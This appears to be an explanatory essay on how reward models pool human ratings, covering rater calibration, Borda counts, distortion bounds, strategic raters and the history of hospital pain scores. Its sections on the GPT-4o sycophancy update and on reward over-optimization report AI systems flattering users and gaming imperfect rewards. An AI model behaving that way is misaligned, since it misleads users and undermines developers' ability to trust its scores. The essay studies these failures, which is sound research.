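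Estimating a shifter and a stretcher takes at least two calibration questions, but the survey's results with 18 suggest that a developer who wants to correct individual raters would need many more. Using 72, four times as many, should roughly halve the standard errors, to about 2 points for the shifter and 0.13 for the stretcher. That many questions would be too much for a volunteer who scores a few responses, but manageable for a hired rater who scores thousands. The developer should spread them over the whole project, since nearly half of the variance in the wellbeing respondents' shifters did not persist for seven weeks.

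## How reward models combine many raters

Even if calibration questions put every rater on the same scale, raters would still disagree about which response is better. A reward model gives each response one score, and developers usually train it without recording who made each judgment, so the score has to represent all the raters at once.

Suppose 60% of raters prefer response A to response B by 1 unit, and the other 40% prefer B by 5 units. If everyone simply names their favourite, A wins by 60 to 40. But if we average the strengths, B wins by 1.4 units, because 0.6 × 1 - 0.4 × 5 = -1.4. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that choices are noisy, which gives a third result:

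```
share choosing A = 0.6 × σ(1) + 0.4 × σ(-5)
                 = 0.6 × 0.731 + 0.4 × 0.007 = 0.44
where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^-x)
```

B wins again, because A's supporters prefer it so weakly that they pick B about 27% of the time, while B's supporters almost never pick A. The noise in raters' choices therefore carries some information about how strong their preferences are, but not much. A reward model trained on these choices would score B only 0.24 higher than A. If the raters were twice as consistent, A would lead again, with 53% of the choices.

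Even when choices are noisy, a minority with strong preferences can lose although the mean favours it. If 70% of raters prefer A and 30% prefer B, with the same strengths as before, the mean favours B by 0.8, but raters choose A 51% of the time. A would keep its majority however strongly the 30% preferred B, because they can't choose B more than 100% of the time. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) use a similar example in *The Sign Estimator* and show that, under idealised conditions, standard training weights each rater's preferences by the variance of that rater's choices. The variance is 0.20 for someone who picks a response 73% of the time and 0.007 for someone who picks it 99.3% of the time, so firm preferences count for much less than they would in a mean.

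Averaging raters' scores is meaningful only if one person's unit is comparable with another's. Suppose B's supporters feel no more strongly than A's but spread their scores five times as widely. On a common scale, both groups have a preference of 1 unit, and the mean favours A by 0.2. The Bradley-Terry model instead sets the unit by how consistently raters choose, so a decisive rater seems to care more than a hesitant one.

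### Hidden context and the Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects raters' judgments but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity, instructions or mood. They proved that when there is hidden context, a reward model trained on pooled comparisons ranks responses by Borda count, which is the average share of comparisons a response wins against the other responses.

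*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof that a reward model's scores rank responses by their average win rates. When training reaches its best fit, each response's predicted average win rate equals its actual one. Against the same opponents, a response with a higher score always has a higher predicted win rate, so it must also have a higher actual one.

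With only two responses, the Borda count is just a vote. A third response can change the winner. Suppose C is a slightly worse rewording of B, so that 60% of raters rank the three A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A. If everyone names their favourite in each pair, the results are:

| Response | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
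| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

When the developer adds a poor copy of B, no rater changes their mind about A and B. A beats both B and the copy head to head, but B now gets the highest score. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this among the known failures of the Borda count. Halpern and colleagues expect near-copies to be common, because language models produce many wordings of the same answer. One remedy they describe gives less weight to responses with many close neighbours, though the developer then has to decide what counts as close.

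Some developers take a majority vote on each pair of responses before training, to remove noise. In this example, that would make A the winner again, because most raters prefer it in both of its comparisons. Taking the vote can therefore change which response the language model learns to give.

The proof also assumes unlimited data and a separate score for every response. Real reward models use the same weights to score all responses, which can cause stranger errors. For example, Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a simple reward model can rank one response above another that every rater prefers.

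The Borda count tends to favour responses that most people find acceptable over ones that divide them, which can be sensible or merely bland. Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example where it does harm. A chatbot advises American students on college admissions, and most of its users come from well-off families. These students slightly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. Training on pooled comparisons makes the chatbot mention the grants less, which greatly harms the few who need them. But Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

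Pooling raters' comparisons ranks responses in the same order as their mean ratings if disagreement among raters is independent and follows the same pattern for every response. No method that uses only comparisons can recover that order in every case. Training on ratings does recover it, because the reward model learns the average rating, but raters who use more of the scale have more influence on that average.

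### How much comparisons can lose

A developer might accept a wrong winner if it were nearly as good as the right one. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the possible loss with a ratio called distortion:

```
distortion = average benefit from the best possible model / average benefit from the trained model
```

A distortion of 2 means that users get half the benefit they could have had. Gölz and colleagues put each person's benefit from a response between 0 and 1, and assume that choices follow the Bradley-Terry model with every gap multiplied by a number β. The higher β is, the more consistently people choose what benefits them. If each rater makes one comparison, no training method can guarantee a distortion below this:

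```
β/2 × (1 + e^-β) / (1 - e^-β)
```

This comes to 1.08 when β is 1 and about 2.5 when β is 5. The proof uses a population in which the comparisons don't reveal which response is best. Suppose 20% of people get a benefit of 1 from response A and 0 from any other, while 80% get 0 from A and 0.1 from any other. With β at 5, the first group picks A 99% of the time and the second picks it 38% of the time, so A wins half of its comparisons, as do the other responses. The comparisons therefore can't distinguish A, which has an average benefit of 0.20, from the others, which each have an average of 0.08.

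Standard training has a weaker guarantee. If nothing limits how far the language model can move from its starting point, Gölz and colleagues prove that the distortion can't exceed the square of the figure above, or about 6.4 when β is 5. With a limit, the worst-case distortion can grow exponentially with β. This can happen when raters mostly compare responses with one that the language model will hardly ever give. The reward model then fits those comparisons well but may misjudge the responses that the language model chooses between.

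Nash learning from human feedback is an alternative that uses no reward model. It trains the language model to give a mix of responses that no other permitted mix would beat on average in comparisons. Its distortion never exceeds the unavoidable minimum, with or without the limit.

These are worst cases, built from populations chosen to make the loss large, so they don't show how much is lost in practice. They also assume that everyone's benefits lie on a common scale and everyone has the same β. If those assumptions fail, the average benefit in the ratio may not mean much.

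Recording who made each comparison can help distinguish indifference from disagreement. Suppose raters split 50 to 50 on two pairs, each with one informative response and one sympathetic response. A rater's first choice won't predict the second if everyone is indifferent, but it will if half the raters firmly prefer informative responses and half firmly prefer sympathetic ones. According to Halpern and colleagues, two comparisons per rater are enough, under certain conditions, to identify the types of rater and how common each is.

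### Getting more from detailed ratings

In *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation*, Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues (2025) tested what a developer can gain by using each rater's answers separately. Thirty-nine crowdworkers in Thailand each used a scale from -5 to +5 to answer 1,020 questions about social attitudes, such as how comfortable they felt discussing politics at family gatherings. The researchers then used the answers of up to 20 workers to predict those of the other 19.

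The simple method adjusted the spread of the first group's answers towards a typical spread. The other method used a small neural network that had learned from other questions how each person's answers related to the second group's. With 11-point ratings, the network needed 54% fewer people to predict as well as averaging did. With 5-point ratings, it needed 44% fewer, or about ten people instead of 18. With yes-or-no answers, it still needed about 17.

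For example, the network can learn that one person usually rates harshly. A -1 from that person then suggests that others will answer more positively, while a -5 suggests that they won't, a distinction that yes-or-no answers don't record.

Kagrecha and colleagues grouped the 11-point ratings into five categories for one test and into positive and negative for another, assigning neutral answers to a side at random. The experiment therefore shows what is lost by discarding detail, as developers do when they reduce graded comparisons to a winner. The researchers did not ask the questions again with fewer options, so the experiment doesn't show how people would have answered a yes-or-no question.

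The savings were smaller for a task closer to reward modeling, predicting what share of people lean each way. The network needed 36% fewer people with 11 points and 29% fewer with five. Collecting its training data reduces the savings further. In the researchers' example, averaging 20 ratings on each of 10,000 questions takes 200,000 ratings. The network would need 14 ratings on each question, plus another 20 on 1,000 of them for training, or 160,000 ratings, a saving of 20%. However, AI raters rarely all judge the same items, and nobody trained a reward model on the combined answers.

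### Predicting a spread of scores

Reward models seem to do worst on responses that raters disagree about. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) found that the scores of reward models and AI graders correlated much less with the average human rating on these responses. That average is less precise when ratings are more spread out, which may account for part of the drop.

One remedy is to have the reward model predict a range of scores for each response. Siththaranjan and colleagues tried this on an Anthropic dataset in which raters judged some pairs by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. They did not give the reward model the criterion used for each pair. In one version of their method, the responses explained 89% of the variation in predicted scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% when the two were combined. A developer could treat such a drop as a warning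 that something is missing from the data.

They also tested the reward models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data rated the harmful answer higher on 25.1% of these prompts. Another version of their method, which predicts a probability for each of a fixed set of scores, did so on 32.1% when they used the average of its predicted scores and on 13.4% when they used the 1st percentile. This version's accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model.

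Both versions treat the scores of two responses as independent, even though the same person judged both. They also can't distinguish two groups of raters who firmly disagree with each other from one group of hesitant raters.

The shape of the predicted range matters too, because a bell curve has only one peak and can't describe a response that half the raters love and half dislike. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) avoids choosing a shape in advance. Its reward model starts from random noise and refines it into a score, as image generators do with pictures, and repeating this many times gives a range of scores. The predicted ranges tended to have more separate peaks when repeated human ratings of a response disagreed more. When Wang and colleagues had only comparisons to train on, though, they set the target scores of the preferred and rejected responses a fixed distance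 apart. A range learned that way can reflect how often raters disagree, but the targets contain no information about how strong their preferences are.

The developer still has to decide how to use the range of scores. Using the lowest ones gives a small group of strong objectors something close to a veto. That makes sense for dangerous requests, but it could keep the chatbot from saying much about political questions.

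### Modelling each rater

If developers know who gave each rating, they can model raters individually. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, starts with a reward model trained on everyone's comparisons and then fits two numbers for each person:

```
predicted rating = offset + slope × reward model's score
```

These do much the same job as the shifter and stretcher. Estimates from only a few ratings would be very unreliable, so the method pulls each person's numbers towards the average, and pulls harder when the data are weaker. Raj tested it on 1,394 raters from PRISM, whose personal average ratings have a standard deviation of 11.5 points, according to *PEARL* (2026). The typical error in predicting a rating fell 8.6%, from 25.5 to 23.3 points on a 100-point scale. Without the pull towards the average, it fell only to 23.7.

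Some of this gain remained when Raj shuffled the reward model's scores, so that part came just from knowing how high each person tends to rate. The reward model picked the preferred response about 68% of the time with or without the correction. A correction with a positive slope can't change which response scores higher, because it keeps the scores in the same order.

This method therefore assumes that people differ in how they use the scale but agree on which responses are better. It can't represent the raters in the opening example, because if the shared reward model puts B first, the correction will predict that A's supporters prefer B too. Raj also found that demographic information is a poor substitute for data on each person. Of the six characteristics tested, only gender had a reliable effect, and it explained 1.8% of the variance in offsets.

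Modelling what each person values could achieve more. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can pick the response that suits a particular user. The best models picked the right response 70% to 75% of the time without information about the user, and a model that had the user's criteria did so 98% to 99% of the time. The higher figure is an upper limit, because those criteria determined the right answers. In practice, a developer has to infer these criteria from what people say and choose. *P-GenRM* (2026) describes a reward model that writes out an evaluation for each user before scoring a response, which makes it slower than one that gives a number directly.

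### Separate models for groups

Most users will never rate enough responses to train a reliable personal reward model, so a developer might group them instead. Aouad and colleagues tested this with 200 simulated people, each played by a language model using real survey answers. An algorithm grouped them by their choices and trained a reward model for each group. Using two groups gave a better estimate of the population's average preferences than ordinary pooling, but three or five groups did worse than two. Each simulated rater made only five comparisons, so the smaller groups may have had too little data.

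A simpler method did better than using any number of groups. Aouad and colleagues kept a single reward model but changed the training penalty to depend mainly on whether the model ranked each pair correctly and hardly at all on its confidence. This reduced the share of pairs on which the model disagreed with the population's average preference from about 12% with standard training to 8%. The theory behind the method assumes that opinions are spread symmetrically around the average, and the method can fail when they are lopsided. In the 70 to 30 example, where a small group feels strongly, it would also choose A.

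Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, instead use groups to give different people different responses. The developer names the groups in advance, and they can overlap. The paper's algorithm learns from one comparison per person. Under the same assumptions about choices and benefits as Gölz and colleagues, it extends the best possible distortion guarantee to every group at once.

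They tested it on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, using the ratings to simulate comparisons and to measure how well each group did. They looked at the whole population and at five overlapping groups defined by age, coffee expertise, gender, having children and working from home. Distortion compares what a group got with the best single mix of coffees for that group (lower is better). In the worst-off group, distortion averaged 1.08 with the new method and 1.28 when Nash learning chose one mix for everyone. Serving all four coffees equally often, without any learning, gave 1.12. Learning a single mix raised the average benefit across the population but lowered it for several groups.

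These groups were useful even though Raj found that demographics predicted very little about how people use a scale. Both findings can hold because age or expertise may predict which coffee someone likes without predicting whether they favour high numbers. Brodkey and colleagues also chose their groups after looking at a separate sample of the ratings, partly to find groups whose tastes differed from the average. A chatbot developer would have to know which groups matter and which ones each user belongs to, both in training and in use. The guarantee covers only the groups that have been specified.

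## What happens when a score has consequences

A rater who knows how a developer will combine the ratings may have a reason to answer dishonestly, and so may a patient whose pain score decides their treatment. Methods for pooling ratings usually assume honest answers. A score can also change because those being evaluated work to raise it, as American hospitals had reason to do with pain ratings. Training a language model creates a similar pressure toward higher scores.

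### Pain as the fifth vital sign

In 1996, James Campbell of the American Pain Society proposed that hospital staff check pain as routinely as the four standard vital signs: temperature, blood pressure, heart rate and breathing rate. Staff can measure those four with instruments, but for pain they have to rely on what the patient reports. According to *Pain as the fifth vital sign*, Campbell proposed that clinicians accept the patient's number and act on it. The Veterans Health Administration, which runs hospitals for military veterans, adopted the idea in 1999. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, introduced standards for assessing and treating pain in 2001.

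Accounts differ on how far the Joint Commission went in promoting pain as the fifth vital sign. *Recent advances in acute pain management* describes it as declaring pain the fifth vital sign in 2001. According to the Bulletin of the American College of Surgeons (2019), the Joint Commission only listed the veterans' programme as one example of how to apply its standards, and removed the example in 2002 after people raised concerns. In The Health Care Blog's *The Joint Commission Pain Standards*, David Baker of the Joint Commission defends the standards as a response to widespread undertreatment of pain.

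Money came in later, through a patient survey called HCAHPS. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs public health insurance for older Americans, launched the survey in 2006, published hospitals' results from 2008 and tied payments to them from 2012. Patients who had needed pain medicine said how often their pain was well controlled and how often staff did everything they could to help, from "never" to "always". CMS's *The HCAHPS Survey, Pain Management, and Opioid Misuse* (2016) works out how much of a hospital's basic Medicare payment depended on these answers:

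```
1/8 of the patient experience score
  × 25% of the overall performance score
  × 1.75% of the basic payment   =  0.055%
```

For a hospital with $100 million in basic payments, that is about $55,000. CMS argued that this was too little to encourage opioid prescribing, and noted that the survey does not mention opioids. But its officials acknowledged that hospitals seemed to be linking survey answers to individual doctors and nurses, a practice they opposed but could not prevent. A doctor whose manager watches their scores may feel much more pressure than you would expect from the $55,000 at stake for the hospital.

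In April 2016, Physicians for Responsible Opioid Prescribing asked CMS to remove the pain questions. CMS took them out of the payment formula that November to end any financial pressure clinicians might feel, but said in the same announcement that there was "no empirical evidence" of an effect on prescribing (CMS, 2016). In January 2018, new questions about how well staff communicated about pain replaced the old ones, as Becker's Hospital Review reported. CMS later dropped pain questions altogether, according to Bateman.

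### Whether the targets raised opioid prescribing

The survey can't have started the opioid epidemic, because opioid sales and overdose deaths were already rising years before 2006, but it could have made the epidemic worse. Given the dates, the earlier campaign and the 2001 standards could have played a larger role. Smetzer and Layson-Wolf wrote that harmful reactions to opioids had increased as hospitals adopted the standards.

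But drug companies were promoting opioids heavily in the same years, and the two influences are hard to separate. According to *U.S. Military veterans and the opioid overdose crisis*, the industry used the "fifth vital sign" slogan in its marketing. *The rising tide of opioid use and abuse* adds that the Joint Commission promoted educational material funded by drug companies or written by people on a drug company's payroll. A review of back pain treatment, *Pain Medication in Chronic Low Back Pain*, concludes that the campaign alone can't explain the growth in oxycodone sales.

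Research on the survey itself has found little link between opioid prescribing and pain scores. In 2017, Lee and colleagues compared Michigan hospitals' HCAHPS pain scores with the amount of opioids their surgical patients received, and found no correlation. Michigan OPEN's *Postoperative Opioid Prescribing and the Pain Scores on Hospital Consumer Assessment* takes this to mean that doctors can prescribe less without hurting their hospital's scores or income. Bloom, Manjunath and colleagues (2021), in *Institutional Reductions in Opioid Prescribing Following Hip Arthroscopy*, reached a similar conclusion using a different satisfaction survey. They found no difference in satisfaction between 88 patients who had hip surgery before their hospital cut opioid prescribing and 25 who had it afterwards. But with so few patients in the second group, the study could reliably detect only a difference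 of about 0.6 standard deviations or more.

These studies test whether opioids raise satisfaction scores. Critics charged that doctors prescribed more because they believed opioids would raise scores, which could be true even if the belief was wrong. In interviews for *Clinical perspectives on hospitals’ role in the opioid epidemic*, several clinicians blamed the payment rule and the vital-sign campaign for inappropriate opioid use. One hospital doctor summed up the attitude as "Pain should be controlled, doesn't matter what dose of pain medication we use". The interviews are good evidence that clinicians felt pressure, but they don't reliably show how much that pressure affected prescribing.

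A better test would track prescribing before and after 2012, both in hospitals whose payments depended on the survey and in the small rural hospitals that could choose whether to take part. The current evidence that the payment rule raised prescribing is weak. The evidence that the earlier campaign raised it is stronger, but nobody has cleanly separated the campaign's effect from that of the marketing.

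### When the patient has something to gain

Patients may also have reasons to change their own scores. Suppose a ward gives stronger medicine to anyone who reports more than 3 out of 10, and sends people home only when they report 3 or less. One patient whose pain is a 3 says 5 to get stronger medicine, and another whose pain is a 5 says 3 to go home. The average is still 4, so the ward's records look accurate even though both patients get the wrong treatment. Rules like this exist. *Recent advances in acute pain management* traces acceptable pain scores for discharge to the Joint Commission's standards.

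Such reports are hard to identify from the scores. *Beyond Average* describes providers who were frustrated by patients who kept giving the same high scores. Some of those patients may have feared losing a prescription. Others may have been in just as much pain as before, or may have taken the top of the scale to mean their own usual worst.

Since 2018, the Joint Commission has considered numerical scores alone inadequate and has stressed how pain affects what patients can do, according to *Cancer pain assessment and management*. Staff can check some of these effects by watching a patient walk or get out of bed. A patient who wants a particular treatment can still exaggerate a limp, but that takes more effort than giving a higher number.

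### The flattering update to GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it markedly more sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

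OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the model's sycophancy to several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In this early assessment, OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably made the problem worse because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, so we can't tell how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings.

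Unlike the patients on the imaginary ward, these users had nothing to gain from a false rating. They probably liked the answers when they rated them. But a user who gets enthusiastic support for quitting their job can give a thumbs-up long before learning whether quitting was a good idea. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI similarly blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

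OpenAI's pre-release checks had the same weakness. The company gave the new model to a small number of users and looked at measures that included thumbs ratings, so a model trained to earn thumbs-ups was likely to do well. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the model because users had responded well. It has since said it will treat such problems as a reason to block a release, even when the numbers look good.

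### How training finds a reward model's mistakes

Training a language model too hard against an imperfect reward model is called over-optimization. The reward keeps rising while the quality of the responses stops improving and may then fall. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example with three possible responses. The reward is 60% true acceptability and 40% something irrelevant, which could be a confident tone:

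| Response | How often the model gives it at first | True acceptability | Irrelevant quality | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| Second | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| Third | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

A developer who checked typical responses would find that the reward model correctly prefers the first to the second. The worst response gets the highest reward, but it is rare. Applying the e^(r/τ) rule for further training, in which a smaller τ lets the model move further from its starting point, gives:

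| τ | How often the model gives the third response | Average reward | Average acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2% | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 0.05 | 5% | 0.61 | 0.86 |
| 0.005 | 69% | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| 0.001 | 100% | 0.64 | 0.40 |

Mild training helps because it mostly replaces the second response with the first, but stronger training replaces the first with the third. This fits the argument in *Chasing the Tail* (2025) that a reward model's accuracy matters most among the best responses.

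In 2023, Gao and colleagues found the same rise and fall in experiments with language models. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) showed in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* that more data helps, but slowly. They used a large reward model in place of human raters and trained much smaller reward models on up to 300,000 of its comparisons. They then used each small model to select the highest-scoring of up to 8,192 responses to a prompt. The maximum improvement in true quality from this selection grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If it were exactly proportional, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would increase the maximum improvement by only about 40%.

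In the main test, the large model's choices contained no noise, so the small models' mistakes did not come from careless or dishonest raters. Real human ratings would add the usual distortions. The slow growth continued when the researchers added enough noise to reverse about a third of the choices.

Quality can also fall early in training. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a study of a legal reasoning model, the average reward rose from -0.35 to -0.09 between steps 15 and 45 of a 476-step run, while accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50% to 33%. On a larger set of 320 questions, training turned 141 right answers into wrong ones and corrected 4. The answers grew by 86 words on average and contained more citations and legal jargon.

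A flawed reward doesn't always lead to this. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that scoring every response too high by the same amount does no harm. Raters who are equally generous to every answer are therefore much less dangerous than raters who are generous only to confident ones. Developers can also collect new feedback on the trained model's responses and retrain the reward model. This slows over-optimization, but each round helps less than the one before, according to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey.

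Hospitals respond to a target much more slowly than a training algorithm does. Between 2008 and 2014, overall patient experience ratings rose by 6.1 percentage points across 3,452 American hospitals, according to the Commonwealth Fund. To raise a score, managers have to think of a method, persuade staff to use it and wait for the next surveys. Doctors can refuse if they think the method harms patients. In AI training, nobody has to think of a method, because the algorithm tries many responses and makes the high-scoring ones more likely, including kinds the developer has never noticed. The evidence that pain targets changed prescribing is weak, but because of these differences, that is little reassurance to AI developers. They can, however, restore an old model within days, whereas hospitals can't take back years of prescriptions.

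### Raters who gain from misreporting

A rater who wants to influence a model may do better by lying. In the earlier example, 60% of raters rank three responses A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A. B comes first, with an average win rate of 70%, and A comes second with 60%. If A's supporters all falsely say that they prefer C to B, B's average drops to 40%, C's rises to 50%, and A wins. A would still win if just over a third of its supporters lied. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* treats this as a reason to design feedback collection with raters' incentives in mind.

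Raters can gain influence over an average just by exaggerating. Someone who would honestly score two responses 60 and 40 can score them 100 and 0 instead, which makes their preference count five times as much.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) proves that a single strategic rater can, in the worst case, make the trained model almost arbitrarily bad for the group. In the paper's example, one rater disagrees with all the others and gains influence by claiming to care strongly about a feature that matters to nobody. The paper also proves that, with k raters, any method that removes every incentive to lie may deliver only 1/k of the best possible average benefit, or a tenth with ten raters. This is because, by a classic voting theorem, such a method must either let one fixed person decide or always choose between the same two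 options.

One compromise is to estimate each rater's preferences separately and then take the median. Suppose five raters want a model to give brevity a weight of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. If the fifth rater claims to want 50, the mean jumps from 3 to 12, but the median stays at 3. This removes most of the incentive to exaggerate if the developer has varied data from every rater and can adjust each feature of the responses independently.

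These proofs show what a strategic rater could achieve, but they don't show how many raters try. A hired rater who is one of hundreds has little influence and may not know how the developer combines the answers. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) argues that raters who take part in many rounds have more opportunity to manipulate the result.

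People with a stake in a public ranking have a stronger motive to influence it, and they may not need to lie to do so. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) examines how someone could favour one model on a voting site by asking only the kinds of question it handles best. Every vote could be sincere, so a check for dishonest votes would not detect the bias. If developers later reused those questions to test new models, the tests would also favour models with similar strengths.

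### Paying raters to agree

For most hired raters, the more obvious temptation is to save effort. Careful reading takes time, and the developer can't see whether a rater has done it. The developer could pay a bonus when two raters make the same choice, but this gives raters with unusual views a reason to hide them. If 70% of raters prefer short answers, a rater who prefers a long one will match a randomly chosen colleague 30% of the time by choosing honestly and 70% of the time by choosing the short one. The data could therefore become almost unanimous even though raters' preferences haven't changed.

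Economists have designed payments that avoid this. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) mentions one called the Bayesian truth serum, in which raters give their own answer and predict how everyone else will answer. Raters earn more for choosing answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. If raters expect 20% to choose the long answer and 30% do, those who chose it earn more than those who chose the short one. In theory, raters earn the most by answering honestly if the others do too, but everyone has to make an extra prediction for each item.

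Developers can also hide questions with known answers among the ordinary ones and pay a bonus to raters who get them right. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) suggests using comparisons on which an existing reward model is most certain. In a test with 90 paid raters, these questions separated accurate raters from inaccurate ones better than obvious checks, such as an instruction to select the first option. The test does not show that a bonus made anyone more careful. The method also largely pays people to agree with the existing reward model. If that model is certain but wrong about flattering answers, raters who dislike flattery will lose bonuses, and their replacements may teach the next reward model the same mistake. Having experts review the questions, as the paper suggests, would reduce this risk.

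The form of the bonus also matters, because a rater who is comfortably above a single pass mark can make less effort and still get the full bonus. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared a pass mark with pay that rises steadily with measured quality. They calculated how much the developer loses by not being able to observe quality directly. Quadrupling the number of checks cuts that loss to about a quarter with steadily rising pay, but only to a little under half with a pass mark.

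They prefer to check whether raters make the same choice when a comparison is repeated. This doesn't penalize unusual opinions, but a rater who always picked the longer response would pass without reading either one.

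## Recovering the strength of a preference

Even a careful, honest rater who reports that one response is better than another leaves out how much better it is. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) gives an example with two models and three prompts. Model A avoids a dangerous medical error on the first prompt, while model B has slightly better spelling or style on the other two. B wins two of the three comparisons. But if the medical fix is worth 100 and each of the other improvements is worth 0.2, A is better overall by 99.6.

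To choose A, the developer needs cardinal feedback, which is feedback whose numbers show how much better one response is.

### What agreement between raters measures

The Bradley-Terry model infers strength from how consistently raters choose the same response, with a gap equal to the logarithm of the odds:

```
gap = log( share choosing the better response / share choosing the other )
```

Suppose raters judge four pairs of responses:

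| What the better response fixes | Share of raters who choose it | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| A slightly awkward phrase | 60% | 0.4 |
| An obvious spelling mistake | 99% | 4.6 |
| A dangerous drug dose that nearly everyone notices | 99% | 4.6 |
| A dangerous drug dose that some raters miss | 80% | 1.4 |

The formula gives the spelling mistake and the obvious overdose the same gap, which is Whitfill and Slocum's main objection to it. The overdose that some raters miss gets a gap less than a third as large. If raters preferred both the spelling fix and the medical fix every time, the best-fitting gap would be infinite for both, and the gaps in the trained reward model would depend on details such as when training stopped.

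Most datasets also contain only one judgment of each pair, so developers can't observe these shares directly. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) point out in *ResponseRank* that a reward model trained in the standard way therefore learns about strength only by generalizing from one comparison to another. With enough similar pairs, it could learn that raters waver over awkward phrases but rarely over spelling. But no amount of this data would show a difference in strength between the two fixes that win 99% of the time.

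### A proof that comparisons are not enough

Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training method can always find the best model if it uses only comparisons between responses to the same prompt. The proof is short. Suppose model A gives the better answer to a medical prompt, model B gives the better answer to a spelling prompt, and they are otherwise the same. Two developers could value these improvements differently:

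| Developer | Value of the better medical answer | Value of the better spelling answer | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs a health service | 100 | 0.2 | A |
| Runs a proofreading service | 1 | 5 | B |

The developers agree on which response is better for each prompt, so their comparisons are identical. A method that uses only comparisons will choose the same model for both developers, and one of them will get the wrong one. More comparisons wouldn't help, because the developers would agree on those too.

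The theorem assumes that choices contain no noise. If raters' choices varied as the Bradley-Terry model assumes, the health service's raters would choose the better medical answer more consistently than the proofreading service's raters, and a large enough dataset would show the difference. The theorem therefore doesn't refute the model if the model's assumption about noise holds. The stronger argument against the model is that consistency is a poor measure of importance.

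The theorem also assumes a single preference, the developer's. Disagreement among raters is a further problem, as in the earlier pooling example, where 60% of raters preferred A by 1 unit and 40% preferred B by 5.

A third condition is that the developer has to make trade-offs. If one available model gave the best response to every prompt, comparisons would be enough to find it. To show that trade-offs occur, Whitfill and Slocum trained a language model with direct preference optimization (DPO) and tracked 100 held-out comparisons. The average penalty fell during training, but 27% of the comparisons had a higher penalty at the end than at the start. Trade-offs would produce this pattern, but so could poor generalization to comparisons the model hasn't seen.

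The proof does not rule out asking raters to compare two improvements instead of two responses. A rater could say, for example, whether the medical fix matters more than the spelling fix. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, such rankings are enough, under reasonable assumptions, to work out the scores except for their zero point and unit. Raters might therefore be able to convey the strength of their preferences without giving numbers.

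### Asking what an improvement is worth

Whitfill and Slocum prefer to ask for a number. Their raters stated their willingness to pay, which is the most they would spend to get the better response instead of the worse one. Economists have long used this question to measure how much people value things. Money has an advantage over a rating scale because $5 is worth five times as much as $1, at least for small sums, while nobody knows how many 1s a 5 is worth. The reward model then learns to match its gaps to the amounts:

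```
penalty = ( (r_better - r_worse) - amount )²
```

Whitfill and Slocum prove that this method always finds the best model if the amounts are accurate and the data cover every prompt and response.

Five hired raters, a mix of students and freelancers, gave more than 25,000 judgments on responses from Chatbot Arena and an Anthropic dataset. They reported that naming an amount took only 6% to 10% longer than choosing a response. One of the highest amounts, 6.34, was for a real answer to a question about data structures instead of a reply that contained only a spreadsheet error. One of the lowest, 0.13, was for a more formal explanation of the term "nuclear family".

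Whitfill and Slocum then compared training on prices with training on choices in three experiments. One used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, so that a rater could say directly which model they preferred overall. The raters also chose a response to each prompt and put a price on the difference. In this setting, training on choices means picking the model whose responses were chosen more often, and training on prices means picking the model with the higher total. Picking by price matched the rater's overall preference, or gave a model they liked equally, in 90.3% of 401 cases, compared with 83.3% for picking by choices.

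The two methods disagreed in 48 cases. The percentages imply that the rater was indifferent in 12 of them, so both methods counted as right. The prices were right in 32 of the other 36.

This is the most direct evidence for the method, but it probably exaggerates the benefit. A rater who has just priced one improvement at $10 and two others at $1 has a strong hint about which model to prefer. Whitfill and Slocum also piloted several versions of the experiment and expanded the one with promising results, which makes a lucky result more likely.

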